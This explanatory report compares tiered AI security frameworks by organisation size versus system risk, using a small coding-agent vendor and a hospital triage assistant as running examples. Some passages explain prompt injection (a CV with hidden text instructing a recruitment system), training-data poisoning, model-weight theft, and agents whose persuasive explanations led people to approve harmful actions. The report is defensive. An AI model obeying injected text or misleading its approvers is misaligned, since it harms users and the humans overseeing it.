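# Tiered security controls for AI systems: scaling by organisation size or by system risk

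## How tiered security frameworks work

A tiered security framework sorts its requirements into levels, and holds some organisations or systems to higher levels than others. Governments, standards bodies and industry groups have long written such frameworks for ordinary computer systems, and in the last few years have written several for artificial intelligence. The frameworks include many of the same security measures but differ in which organisations or systems must meet the most demanding requirements.

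A tiered framework's scaling basis is the property it uses to decide how deep an organisation's security should be. Suppose a company with twelve employees sells an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on its own, and this agent can change the code of thousands of customers. A retailer with 30,000 staff, meanwhile, has a chatbot that answers employees' questions about holiday leave. A framework that scales by headcount and budget would call for deeper security at the retailer, which can pay for a security department. A framework that scales by the damage the AI system could do would call for deeper security at the twelve-person company, because one hijacked agent could plant faulty code in thousands of products, while a hijacked leave chatbot would mostly give wrong answers about leave.

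### Controls and tiers

A control is one specific safeguard that someone can check, such as logging every action an AI agent takes. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a control more broadly in *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), as any safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system and its information. A tier is a named set of controls that applies to one class of organisations or systems, and higher tiers usually include the lower ones. NIST has three security tiers, for low-impact, moderate-impact and high-impact systems. It calls them baselines because they are starting points. An organisation then adds or removes controls, and must record its reasons for anything it leaves out.

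A higher tier can add controls that lower tiers lack. NIST's moderate baseline, for example, adds least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. A higher tier can also require a stronger version of a control that lower tiers already include. All three NIST baselines include account management, but the moderate and high baselines require the organisation to automate parts of it, and the high baseline also requires monitoring accounts for unusual use.

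The remaining way to tier a framework is to keep the controls the same at every level and require stronger proof that they work. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes an industry-run scheme of this kind that holds every provider to the same catalogue of AI controls. At the lowest level, the provider completes a self-assessment questionnaire. Software can then check the answers, and at the next level an independent assessor examines the provider. Adversarial testing goes further still, with specialists attacking the system and reporting how far they got.

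Proving that a product meets a security level takes money and time. Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, has seven levels of rigour. According to *Common Criteria Evaluations*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Texas at Austin, a level 2 evaluation costs $100,000 to $170,000 and takes four to six months, while level 4 costs $300,000 to $750,000 and takes one to two years. Those figures are for conventional products. At that pace, an AI company that replaced its model every few months would have stopped selling the evaluated version by the time it was certified.

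### One control at three depths

The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists testable requirements at three levels. Its limits on what an agent may do are a good example of how requirements change from one level to the next. The details here come from a draft chapter, *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, and OWASP reworded some of its items before release.

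At the lowest level, the software around the model restricts which tools the agent may call and with what values. It also blocks privileged or irreversible actions, such as merging code, moving money or deleting data, until a human approves. At the twelve-person company, the agent would write a fix, and someone would then have to accept it.

That leaves several gaps. The person approving may see only a summary of the change, an attacker may swap the change after approval, or someone may reuse an old approval. The middle level closes these gaps by requiring the request to show the whole action, tying the approval to that exact action with a cryptographic signature or similar code, and making each approval expire after one use. The surrounding software also checks permission again at every call, and nothing the model writes can override that check, including a claim that the user has permission.

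At the highest level, the organisation must plan for bad actions that get past its other controls. It must define how to undo any action that can be undone, and test that the method works. Its security tests must also provoke runaway loops and partial failures to confirm that the agent stops safely. For the twelve-person company, this would mean rehearsing how to remove a bad change from thousands of customers' code, which is much more work than adding an approval button.

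NIST's least-privilege control is similar, and its wording is broad enough to cover agents. As quoted in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, it applies to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users". NIST's low baseline requires a system to enforce whatever access rules exist, but doesn't require those rules to be narrow. The moderate baseline adds least privilege, reviews of users' privileges and logs of privileged functions. The high baseline adds limits on running privileged commands over a network. An agent with far more access than it needs could therefore meet NIST's low tier and fail OWASP's, so it is hard to tell what a tier requires from its name alone.

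### Maturity, assurance and security levels

Frameworks also number their grades in much the same way while grading different things. Three kinds are easy to mix up.

| Kind of grade | What it grades | What a high grade leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity level | An organisation's whole security programme | Whether any particular AI system is secure |
| Assurance level | How thoroughly one system is secured and verified | How the rest of the organisation is run, and which attackers the system would stop |
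| Security level | Protection against a stated class of attacker | Whether the organisation can keep that protection up |

A maturity level describes how developed a programme is. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* (2026) divides a company's AI security work into twelve categories and grades each from 1, where no AI-specific capabilities exist, to 5, where the work is largely automated and improves itself. The Alliance says the model cannot determine whether a given AI project is secure, and refers readers to its catalogue of controls for that. It advises most organisations against aiming for level 5 in most categories, and considers level 2 or 3 a reasonable first target for a smaller organisation.

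An assurance level applies to a single system. OWASP's three assurance levels combine stronger controls with deeper verification, while Common Criteria levels measure only the care taken in developing and evaluating the product. According to the University of Texas at Austin notes, a certificate therefore means that the evaluators worked carefully and in good faith, not that the product is secure.

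A security level is defined by the kind of attacker it is meant to protect against. IEC 62443, a series of standards for the control systems of factories and utilities, has four levels. According to a summary by ISAGCA, the cybersecurity alliance of the International Society of Automation, level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations, level 2 against deliberate violations by people with simple means and generic skills, and level 3 against people with sophisticated means, moderate resources and specialist knowledge. In AI, the term usually refers to SL1 to SL5, five levels of protection against model theft that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out for the research organisation RAND in 2024.

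A high grade of one kind does not imply a high grade of another, partly because of how the standards define them. IEC 62443 has no formal relationship between maturity and security levels, as the certification company exida points out in *IEC 62443 levels, levels and more levels*. A firm could in principle build a system of the highest security level with an ad hoc process, the lowest level of maturity. exida doubts that such a system would live up to its grade, because nobody could count on the process working twice. exida sells certification that examines both, so it has an interest in making this argument, but the argument seems right, and the two grades probably do depend on each other in practice.

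The Digital Twin Consortium's *IoT Security Maturity Model* (2024), written with the committee behind IEC 62443, distinguishes security levels from maturity. A security level measures the strength of a protection, such as the strength of its cryptography, while maturity is the degree of confidence that the protections fit the organisation's needs. A company can omit a practice and still count as mature if omitting it was the right decision. A retailer could therefore deserve an excellent maturity grade while giving its chatbot for staff leave very little protection.

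*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) quantifies a related gap between conforming to a standard and having well-developed practices. The researchers broke ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for the policies and processes an organisation uses to manage its AI, into 159 audit questions. They then audited a fictional operator of autonomous vehicles on paper and scored how developed each practice was. Of the audit entries, 89.9% conformed to the standard, but only 34.3% of those reached the category the researchers call high assurance. Under other reasonable definitions of that category, the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2%. Because the operator is fictional, the study shows that an organisation can pass the audit with poorly developed practices, but doesn't estimate how many real ones do. Even the high-assurance entries rest on audit records, without any attempt to break into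 a vehicle.

### What is new in securing AI

Much of AI security is ordinary computer security, such as patches, access rules and logs. But AI systems also give attackers more to steal and more ways to attack.

The most valuable thing to steal is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them can run the model without the owner's safeguards and without paying to train it. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, Irregular's summary of the 2024 RAND report, the report identified 38 distinct attack routes. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Some of the routes are obvious. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that weights are still sometimes kept on researchers' own laptops. The talk leaves aside open-weight models, whose weights the developer has published.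 RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the analysis to the know-how behind models, which is also worth stealing. Some of it can leak in a brief conversation or through a glance at a screen.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while in use, and the model follows them. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruitment system to approve it for interview. SQL injection, an older attack, similarly smuggles commands into a database through a web form, but programmers can prevent it by keeping data and commands strictly apart. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that this remedy is unavailable for language models, because they have no inherent distinction between data and instructions,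 and filters and special training only add one on top. It recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with real authority whom an outsider can talk into misusing it. If prompt injection cannot be ruled out, it is sensible to limit what a tricked system can do, which is why limits on agents matter so much in the newer frameworks.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants material in the data a model learns from, or tampers with the model itself, so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) lists poisoning among this year's ten main risks for applications built on language models. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection still ranks first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and then excessive agency, where an AI system has more freedom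 to act than is safe.

Agents increase these risks because they hold passwords, keys and access tokens for other systems. A prompt injection that would make a chatbot give a bad answer can make an agent misuse any of its permissions. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) reports forged messages that misdirected whole groups of agents, false signals that spread through automated pipelines, and agents whose polished explanations led people to approve harmful actions. Such explanations weaken any framework that relies on human approval, which is a good reason to show approvers the full action rather than the agent's account of it.

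### Who has to act, and what decides the tier

The developer is the organisation that trains a model. The deployer puts an AI system to use, often with a model that someone else trained. One company can be both. Each can apply controls only to what it holds. A deployer that reaches a model over the internet cannot guard the weights, which it never has, but it decides which credentials its agent gets. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore marks every objective in its maturity model with the kinds of deployment it applies to: a model on the company's own infrastructure, a model that a cloud provider manages, or a model that the company reaches directly from its provider or inside another product.

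Tiered frameworks set the tier in four different ways. The CIS Controls, a general security checklist, use the organisation's size, resources and risk profile. AISVS uses the system's purpose, so a low-stakes internal tool needs less protection than a system running critical infrastructure. RAND's levels depend on how capable the model is and which attackers would therefore want it. Other rules place the heaviest duties on large developers, identified by revenue or by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

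Few frameworks scale controls by size or risk alone. NIST chooses a system's baseline by the worst harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, regardless of the organisation's size. But NIST also assumes that organisations have the structure and resources to carry out the baselines, and acknowledges that small businesses may not. It lets them substitute other controls. For example, a small organisation with too few people to separate duties, such as making a change and approving it, may rely on more frequent audits or stronger staff screening instead.

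## The case for scaling by organisation size and resources

NIST writes its tiers first and then makes exceptions for small organisations. The CIS Controls instead base their lowest tier on what an organisation with little money and hardly any security expertise can do, and each higher tier adds work for organisations with more of both. The Cloud Security Alliance's maturity model also makes allowances for size, and so does EU law, mostly on paperwork and fines.

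### The CIS Implementation Groups

The CIS Controls, from the US non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), consist of 153 safeguards under 18 headings, such as data protection and malware defences. CIS's *Implementation Groups* divides the safeguards into three cumulative tiers. Implementation Group 1 (IG1) has 56 safeguards, IG2 adds 74 and IG3 adds 23, so a company in IG2 has 130 to implement. These figures are for version 8, and the total is still 153 in version 8.1.

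CIS introduced the groups in version 7.1 because, in its experience, organisations of every size needed more help to get started. It first chose a core set for organisations with limited resources, expertise and exposure to risk, favouring measures that work with technology and processes they generally already have. IG1 is therefore mostly routine work. It includes eight of the nine safeguards on staff training and four of the five on data recovery, along with unique passwords, automatic patching and lists of the company's devices and software. It includes none of the 30 safeguards on network monitoring, application software security and penetration testing (where specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses). IG1 requires companies to collect and store logs, but the requirement to review them starts in IG2.

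CIS describes the typical IG1 enterprise as small to medium-sized, with limited IT and security expertise. Its main concern is staying in operation, and its data is of low sensitivity, mostly employee and financial information. IG2 is for enterprises that run IT for several departments with differing risk profiles. IG3 is for enterprises that employ security experts and hold sensitive or confidential data. IG1 controls should stop general, untargeted attacks, while IG3 controls should prevent sophisticated attacks or lessen their impact.

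The group descriptions combine size, expertise, complexity and data sensitivity, and each organisation decides for itself which group fits. These properties often go together, since a hospital chain has more staff, more specialists and more sensitive records than a bakery. But for the twelve-person company whose agent changes its customers' code, size and expertise point to IG1, even though access to thousands of customers' code is far more sensitive than a payroll file. The groups also classify whole enterprises, so the low-stakes leave chatbot at the retailer with 30,000 staff is in the same group as the retailer's payment systems.

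### How CIS applies the groups to AI

In April 2026 CIS published three companion guides that apply version 8.1 of its Controls to AI. Models, agents, and the connections between AI and outside tools each have a separate guide because each has its own weaknesses. The guides interpret the existing safeguards for AI without adding a new framework. CIS produced them with two security companies, Astrix and Cequence, and Astrix was the principal author of two. Sander (2026), who works at Astrix, writes in *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP* that every guide covers all 18 Controls and applies the Implementation Groups throughout. A company can therefore keep its existing group and use it to decide which AI safeguards to adopt first.

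CIS's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models Companion Guide* (2026) covers text-generating models from training to retirement. One risk it covers is that a provider can update a model without telling customers, and the model may then behave differently. According to CIS's *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer*, the guide addresses this by treating models like other software, with fixed versions, a register and integrity checks.

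CIS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) covers planning, tool use and multi-step work. The third guide, CIS's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* (2026), covers an open standard that connects AI systems to outside tools and data. An MCP server can change the tools it offers after a company has approved it, so a safe server can become dangerous. CIS's *Securing the Integration Protocol* recommends that companies block new capabilities by default. Small companies can probably manage this rule, because it is mostly a setting and doesn't need someone on duty.

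Other safeguards take more work, and how much of it a company takes on depends on its implementation group. IG1 includes a software inventory (safeguard 2.1). Sander recommends starting with inventories that cover models, agents, MCP clients and servers, and the credentials that connect them. A twelve-person company could keep such a list by hand. IG2 adds automated inventory tools. Microsoft's *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance* describes one such tool, which scans running processes, configuration files and code repositories for unregistered agents.

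Allowlisting (safeguard 2.5), which lets only approved software run, starts in IG2. The equivalent for an agent is a fixed list of tools it may call, which CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* gives as one of the agent guide's requirements. Threat modelling (safeguard 16.14), which is in IG3, means working out in advance how an attacker might abuse an application, for example by hiding instructions in a file that a coding agent will read.

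Some of the AI guidance does not fit the older tiers well. CIS calls least privilege "absolutely non-negotiable" for agents and wants a human to approve every high-impact action. In the general Controls, IG1 restricts administrator privileges and access to data, but role-based access control starts only in IG3, and the inventory of service accounts (accounts that software uses) starts in IG2. A small company that followed only those group labels could list its agents and overlook the accounts they act through. Sander considers such accounts and credentials the layer where agent risk becomes a risk to the whole enterprise. Astrix specialises in securing them, so it has a commercial reason to stress them, but the emphasis seems right because an agent can only do damage through the access it has.

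In July CIS (2026) added a spreadsheet workbook in which a company can assign owners and track safeguards across its models, agents and MCP components. It covers asset visibility and governance, secure software and supply chains, and data protection. CIS advertises filters for function, asset type and control domain. These suit a team that wants to see everything relevant to one agent, but are less obviously useful to a small company looking for its IG1 tasks.

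*Applying CIS Controls to AI Workflows* (Ventura, 2026) gives a reason to build on a general checklist: AI-specific frameworks assume that a company already has conventional security. Existing security frameworks need interpretation before they work for AI, but a company without backups or patching would get little from a standard that starts with prompt injection.

### A maturity model with adjustable targets

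CIS assigns a fixed list of safeguards to each group. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Security Maturity Model of May 2026 instead lets a company choose a separate target for each part of its security programme.

The model's twelve categories fall into three domains. The foundational domain covers governance, technical enforcement of policy, identity and access, and monitoring. The structural domain covers infrastructure, models, applications and data. The procedural domain covers risk and provider assessment, AI in software development and supply chains, compliance, and incident response. Level 1 has no objectives because there is nothing yet to measure. Levels 2 to 5 each have one to three objectives per category, and meeting one suggests that the company is at or near that level.

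The Cloud Security Alliance chose these objectives to tell one level from the next, and they aren't a full list of what a company needs. Some describe practices that a company should outgrow. For instance, reconciling records from three sources by hand can indicate Level 2, because it shows that a process exists but isn't yet automated.

Companies can also use the labels for the three deployment types to shorten the list. A company that only uses models directly from their provider, or inside another product, can filter out the objectives meant for other deployments. This probably helps small companies as much as any allowance for size, because a company that rents its model has no training cluster to protect.

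The Cloud Security Alliance suggests Levels 2 to 3 for smaller organisations and as a starting point for those new to AI. For many enterprises, it considers Levels 3 to 4 reasonable across the foundational and structural categories, with Levels 4 to 5 in the few categories that matter most to them. Its reason is that moving from Level 4 to Level 5 often adds a lot of cost, which the extra reduction in risk doesn't justify for many uses.

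This advice depends on more than size. The Cloud Security Alliance gives an example of a small organisation that deliberately stays at Level 3 in most categories, but specifies that the organisation's use of AI is low-risk. The twelve-person company with the coding agent wouldn't qualify. The model also assumes that an organisation already runs a general security programme, such as one based on the NIST Cybersecurity Framework or ISO/IEC 27001. A company still working through IG1 may not have one, and should probably finish IG1 first.

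### Size inside the EU's risk-based law

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, and the test is the same for small and large companies. The Act takes size into account when it sets out how a provider (roughly, the developer) must document and manage its compliance.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended several reliefs for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms. Lawmakers reasoned that small mid-caps face administrative burdens similar to those of SMEs, and that a growing firm shouldn't become subject to the rules for large enterprises all at once.

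| Relief | Who gets it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A simplified form for technical documentation | SMEs and small mid-caps | The documentation must still demonstrate that the system complies |
| Quality management in proportion to the provider's size | All providers, and SMEs and small mid-caps in particular | The provider must keep the rigour and protection that compliance requires |
| Simplified versions of some parts of quality management | SMEs without partner or linked enterprises | The system must still meet the high-risk requirements |
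| A lower ceiling on fines | Small mid-caps (SMEs already had one) | For small mid-caps, the ceiling doesn't extend to fines for prohibited AI practices |

The third relief, previously limited to microenterprises, now covers SMEs that have no partner or linked enterprises, but not small mid-caps. The Act states each maximum fine as both a sum of money and a percentage of turnover, and a small mid-cap now faces whichever is lower. National authorities must also consider the economic viability of SMEs and small mid-caps when they impose penalties.

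The security duties do not vary with the provider's size. The European Union made no exception for SMEs or small mid-caps to the requirements for high-risk systems on cybersecurity (Article 15), risk management (Article 9), automatic logging (Article 12) or human oversight (Article 14). Providers of every size must also monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents. A twelve-person developer of a high-risk system could therefore describe its defences on a simpler form, but those defences would have to meet the same legal requirements as a multinational's.

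The omnibus offers companies of any size one shortcut on cybersecurity. A high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The EU also postponed the high-risk duties for everyone. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of a listed use, such as certain biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered through product-safety law.

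EU lawmakers responded to the burden on small firms by relaxing one duty for all firms. The AI Act had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The EU concluded that this created an extra compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises, and now requires only that companies take measures to support such knowledge.

### Why a short list may protect more than a long one

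The first argument for scaling by resources is that some controls work only if the organisation has enough staff to operate them. An intrusion detection system produces alerts, and someone has to read them, work out which are real and act on those, sometimes at night. In a company where nobody has that job, the system mostly provides a record to consult after a break-in. Similarly, if a company requires human approval of an AI agent's actions, an engineer who has to approve hundreds of changes a day on top of other work will soon approve them without reading them, so the company will meet the requirement on paper but get little protection from it.

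For this reason, defenders of the CIS approach would rather have 56 safeguards that work than 153 that exist partly in a policy document. CIS presents the groups as a way to focus scarce security resources. The order of the safeguards also matters, because a company can't restrict its agents to approved tools before it knows which agents it has. Without an order, a small company may start with whatever is easiest or whatever a customer's questionnaire mentions. IG1 also concentrates on common, untargeted attacks, which don't depend on the victim being important. CIS defends that choice with its Community Defense Model, an analysis of which attack techniques its safeguards stop.

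The other part of the argument is that many compliance costs are fixed. The cheapest Common Criteria evaluation cited earlier costs about $100,000, which is more than $8,000 per employee for the twelve-person company and a little over $3 for the retailer. Documentation costs are similar, since a provider has to describe how its system works whether it has ten customers or ten million. *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), from the trade association ACT, reports its members' concern that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies. ACT represents companies that would have to pay these costs, but EU lawmakers accepted part of its objection. The recitals of the omnibus describe the compliance burden as heavier than expected.

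They don't estimate the size of this burden, or separate the costs that every provider bears from those that grow with the company. The claim that some costs are fixed seems sound, because an assessor doesn't need less time just because the seller is small. But a small company may also sell a simpler product, which would be cheaper to document and test, so it is uncertain how much of the burden is fixed. Fixed costs are also a better argument for shorter forms and cheaper assessments than for weaker security.

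The main objection is that a small company can run a dangerous system. If the twelve-person company judged itself by size and worked only through IG1, it could skip a secure development process, an inventory of third-party software components, and separation between test and live systems, all of which start in IG2. It could also skip application penetration testing and threat modelling, which start in IG3. These are the measures one would most want from a company whose product writes other people's software. IG1 is also meant to defend against untargeted attacks, but a company with access to thousands of customers' code is an obvious target for someone who wants to reach those customers.

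Defenders of the groups can answer that this misreads them. CIS tells every enterprise to start with IG1, but it doesn't tell small ones to stop there. It describes IG1 as a basis for more sophisticated action where needed, and it bases the groups on risk profile as well as resources. On this reading, a company's resources determine where it starts, but how far it has to go depends on its risks. The twelve-person company should therefore complete IG1 and then move on to the software safeguards in the higher groups, despite its size.

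This reading is fair, and it answers the charge that CIS wants small companies to have weak security. But it considerably weakens the case for scaling by size, because the system's risk would then decide the final tier. It also relies on the company to notice that it needs more security. CIS's description of an IG1 enterprise covers the company's own data and downtime, but not the harm its product could do to customers. A small company without security staff could decide in good faith that it fits that description and adopt nothing beyond IG1.

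Even a company that notices may not have the staff for the safeguards it needs. It can hire help, buy some of the work as a service, or reduce what the system can do. If the coding agent could only propose changes, and each customer had to review and merge them, it would be much harder to plant faulty code through a hijacked agent, and the twelve-person company would have less to defend.

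## The case for scaling by what the system is used for

Restricting the coding agent to proposing changes would lower its risk without changing the size of the company that sells it. Frameworks that scale by use therefore set the tier by the harm a system could cause in the task it is used for, so the same organisation can have one system in the lowest tier and another in the highest.

### How US agencies rate their systems

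US federal agencies have rated their systems by potential harm for about twenty years. Under FIPS 199, a standard that NIST published in 2004, an agency considers three kinds of failure. Outsiders may read the information (a loss of confidentiality), someone may alter it (integrity), or people may be unable to use the system when they need it (availability). The agency rates the harm from each as low, moderate or high. Under FIPS 200, which followed in 2006, the highest of the three becomes the rating of the whole system:

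system impact = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

The agency then starts from the matching baseline in NIST SP 800-53B, the set of control baselines described earlier.

| Rating | Harm from the loss | Harm to people | Controls in the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | Minor | 149 |
| Moderate | Serious | Significant, but no deaths or life-threatening injuries | 287 |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | Deaths or life-threatening injuries | 370 |

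The counts include enhancements, which are additions that make a basic control stronger.

Suppose a hospital has an AI assistant that uses patients' symptoms and records to suggest how urgently each patient needs a doctor. Leaked records could cause significant harm but would rarely put a life at risk, so confidentiality is moderate. If the assistant goes down, nurses can sort patients by hand, only more slowly, so availability is moderate too. But an attacker who altered the urgency ratings could keep a patient who is having a heart attack in the waiting room, so integrity is high. The highest of the three sets the starting point, so the hospital would start from 370 controls. If the hospital used the same model to sort requests for routine eye tests, integrity would probably be moderate, and the hospital would start from 287.

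Under this rule, one high rating requires the high baseline for all three properties, but SP 800-53B allows exceptions. For example, if a control protects only availability, the hospital may use the moderate version, provided its risk assessment supports the change.

The rating also covers only how bad a failure would be, not how likely it is. If a failure would be equally bad for both, a system that nobody has a reason to attack starts from the same baseline as one that a foreign government is trying to enter. Agencies are supposed to consider likelihood afterwards, when they add and remove controls.

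### NIST's unfinished guidance for AI

The baselines date from 2020 and have no controls specifically for prompt injection or poisoned training data. NIST plans to fill this gap with overlays, which adapt the ordinary controls to a particular kind of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* covers five planned use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until 20 October 2026, and renamed it because a September executive order told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The overlays still cover ordinary AI systems.

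For a January workshop, NIST (2026) outlined the overlay for predictive AI. NIST assumes that the system is rated moderate and that the organisation has already applied the moderate baseline. Each entry gives when in the model's life a control matters, how to adapt it for AI, and which known attack it addresses. Least privilege, for instance, extends to models and data pipelines as well as to people. NIST also proposes penetration testing, which the ordinary baselines require only for high-impact systems.

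The triage assistant doesn't fit this outline well, because it is rated high and the outline assumes a moderate rating. The hospital would have to apply the high baseline and work out for itself whether the AI-specific controls should also be stronger. NIST asked reviewers for alternatives to the moderate assumption and intends to revisit it. The planned overlays differ by the kind of AI, not the amount of harm, so they don't yet extend the federal method to AI.

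NIST's overlays are also late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, then moved the target to the quarter ending in June in its January outline. In May, NIST manager Victoria Pillitteri expected the agency to release its cybersecurity profile for AI and accompanying overlay guidance "sometime this summer", according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). When NIST updated its project page on 20 October, the January outline was still the newest overlay text there. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources, and organisations will be free to use as much or as little of it as they like.

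The Cyber AI Profile, which Pillitteri mentioned, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, covers the security of AI systems, attacks that use AI, and the use of AI in defence. NIST held working sessions on it in April and May 2026, and NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, which uses the new name, lists its status as "Reviewing Comments". The profile describes outcomes that an organisation should reach, so a security team would still need a list of controls to reach them.

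### OWASP's three levels

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* already provides such a list. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters. The chapters range from training data to monitoring, with one on agents and another on MCP, the protocol that connects AI systems to outside tools. Each requirement belongs to one of three levels, and an organisation picks its target level based on the system's risk profile.

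Level 1 is for every AI application, including internal tools and low-risk systems. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and OWASP recommends at least this level for most production systems. Level 3 is for critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, regulated industries and high-value targets. The triage assistant would therefore belong in Level 3. The twelve-person company's coding agent probably would too, because its access to thousands of customers' code makes it a high-value target.

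Suppose the hospital lets the triage assistant order tests and move patients up the queue. The limits on agents described earlier would then apply. At Level 1, a nurse has to approve any privileged or irreversible action. At Level 2, the nurse must see the whole action, and the approval is valid only for that patient and that order. At Level 3, the hospital must also have tested a way to undo a wrong change to the queue. If the assistant could only suggest an urgency rating, most of these requirements would not apply.

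The released standard also requires the credentials that identify an agent to be replaced on a defined schedule, so that a stolen credential stops working. Its other limits on agents, listed in Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, include budgets that stop runaway agents, isolation of their tools, permission checks while they run, and a kill switch. Beard works for LRQA, which sells AI penetration testing, and presents the standard as a way to get evidence that a written AI policy can't provide. This seems right, since a tester can try to make an agent exceed its budget but can't easily test a statement that the company uses agents responsibly.

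OWASP deliberately leaves out a method for assessing risk, so an organisation has to use its own, and the level descriptions don't always make clear which level applies. Two careful teams could choose different levels for the retailer's leave chatbot. It is an internal tool, which suggests Level 1, but if it looks up how many days each employee has left, it also processes personal data, which suggests Level 2.

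### The EU's high-risk category

Lawmakers can remove some of this discretion by naming the uses themselves. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk in the EU's law. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and, since this month, systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Below these are high-risk systems, limited-risk systems, and systems with minimal or no risk. The Act imposes few or no duties on the last group.

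A system can become high-risk under the Act through its use or through product-safety law. Annex III lists the uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. The list includes emergency patient triage, so it covers the hospital's assistant. The product-safety route covers AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The postponed duties start in 2027 for listed uses and in 2028 for the product route. Triage software may also count as a medical device, and its provider would then have to check both routes.

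The product route depends partly on whether the AI is a safety component, and in July the European Union clarified what counts as one. A component has a safety function if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. AI that detects overheating and shuts a machine down counts, but AI that only improves a factory's energy use normally does not. A convenience feature still counts if its failure would endanger people. The EU also moved machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk rules and will regulate AI in machinery through machinery law.

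Article 15 contains the cybersecurity duty for high-risk systems. They must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must also have measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks specific to AI:

- poisoning of the training data, or of ready-made components used in training
- inputs designed to make the model err
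- attacks on confidentiality
- attacks that exploit flaws in the model.

For the triage assistant, the provider would have to consider whether someone could corrupt the records the model was trained on, and whether a patient could word a description of symptoms so that it wrongly produces a higher rating. Article 15 requires measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" and leaves the detail largely to technical standards, so it has no equivalent of NIST's 370 controls. A provider that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised for this purpose is presumed to comply. EU relief for smaller firms, covered above, does not lower the duty under Article 15.

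A list of uses is more predictable than a general question about harm, but it can leave out dangerous systems. Annex III doesn't list software development, so the twelve-person company's agent would normally fall outside the high-risk category despite its broad access. EU lawmakers chose the listed uses for their effects on health, safety and fundamental rights, not for the damage an attacker could do with a system's access.

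### Scoring an agent by its permissions

In July 2026, Liu, Saxena and Asthana of the Responsible AI Institute published *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which rates that access directly. It is meant for organisations that build their own agents. The user scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. System reach, for example, scores 1 for a single internal system, 2 for several and 3 for third-party systems. Other dimensions cover what the agent may do, how many people a failure would affect, whether its actions can be undone, what data it sees, and how much it remembers. The user also picks one of five autonomy levels, from an agent that acts only on command to one that a person only watches.

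An agent is in Tier 3 if any dimension scores 3 or if it has the highest autonomy level. It is in Tier 1 only if every dimension scores 1, and everything else is in Tier 2. The tiers determine which controls Liu and colleagues recommend:

- Tier 1 has documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs.
- Tier 2 adds measures such as limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring.
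- Tier 3 can include outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators and approval by the board.

The formula also includes an average score, with 1.5 as the threshold for Tier 2. Liu and colleagues intend the average to separate low risk from medium risk, but under their published rules it can't change the result. An average above 1 requires at least one score of 2 or more, which already rules out Tier 1. In effect, the highest score decides the tier, as in FIPS 200, but ARC scores twelve dimensions instead of three.

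Liu and colleagues applied the scheme to typical examples of seven kinds of agent:

| Kind of agent | Average score | Dimensions scoring 3 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 2.33 | 4 | 3 |
| Tool-using agent | 2.08 | 2 | 3 |
| Physical agent, such as a driverless car | 1.92 | 4 | 3 |
| Decision support | 1.42 | 1 | 3 |
| Payment or purchasing agent | 1.25 | 0 | 2 |
| Knowledge assistant | 1.17 | 0 | 2 |
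| Coding assistant that only suggests code | 1.17 | 0 | 2 |

The triage assistant is a decision-support system. Its average score would be fairly low if a nurse always made the final decision, but its access to regulated health data alone would put it in Tier 3. Liu and colleagues want this result because no number of low scores should cancel out one serious risk.

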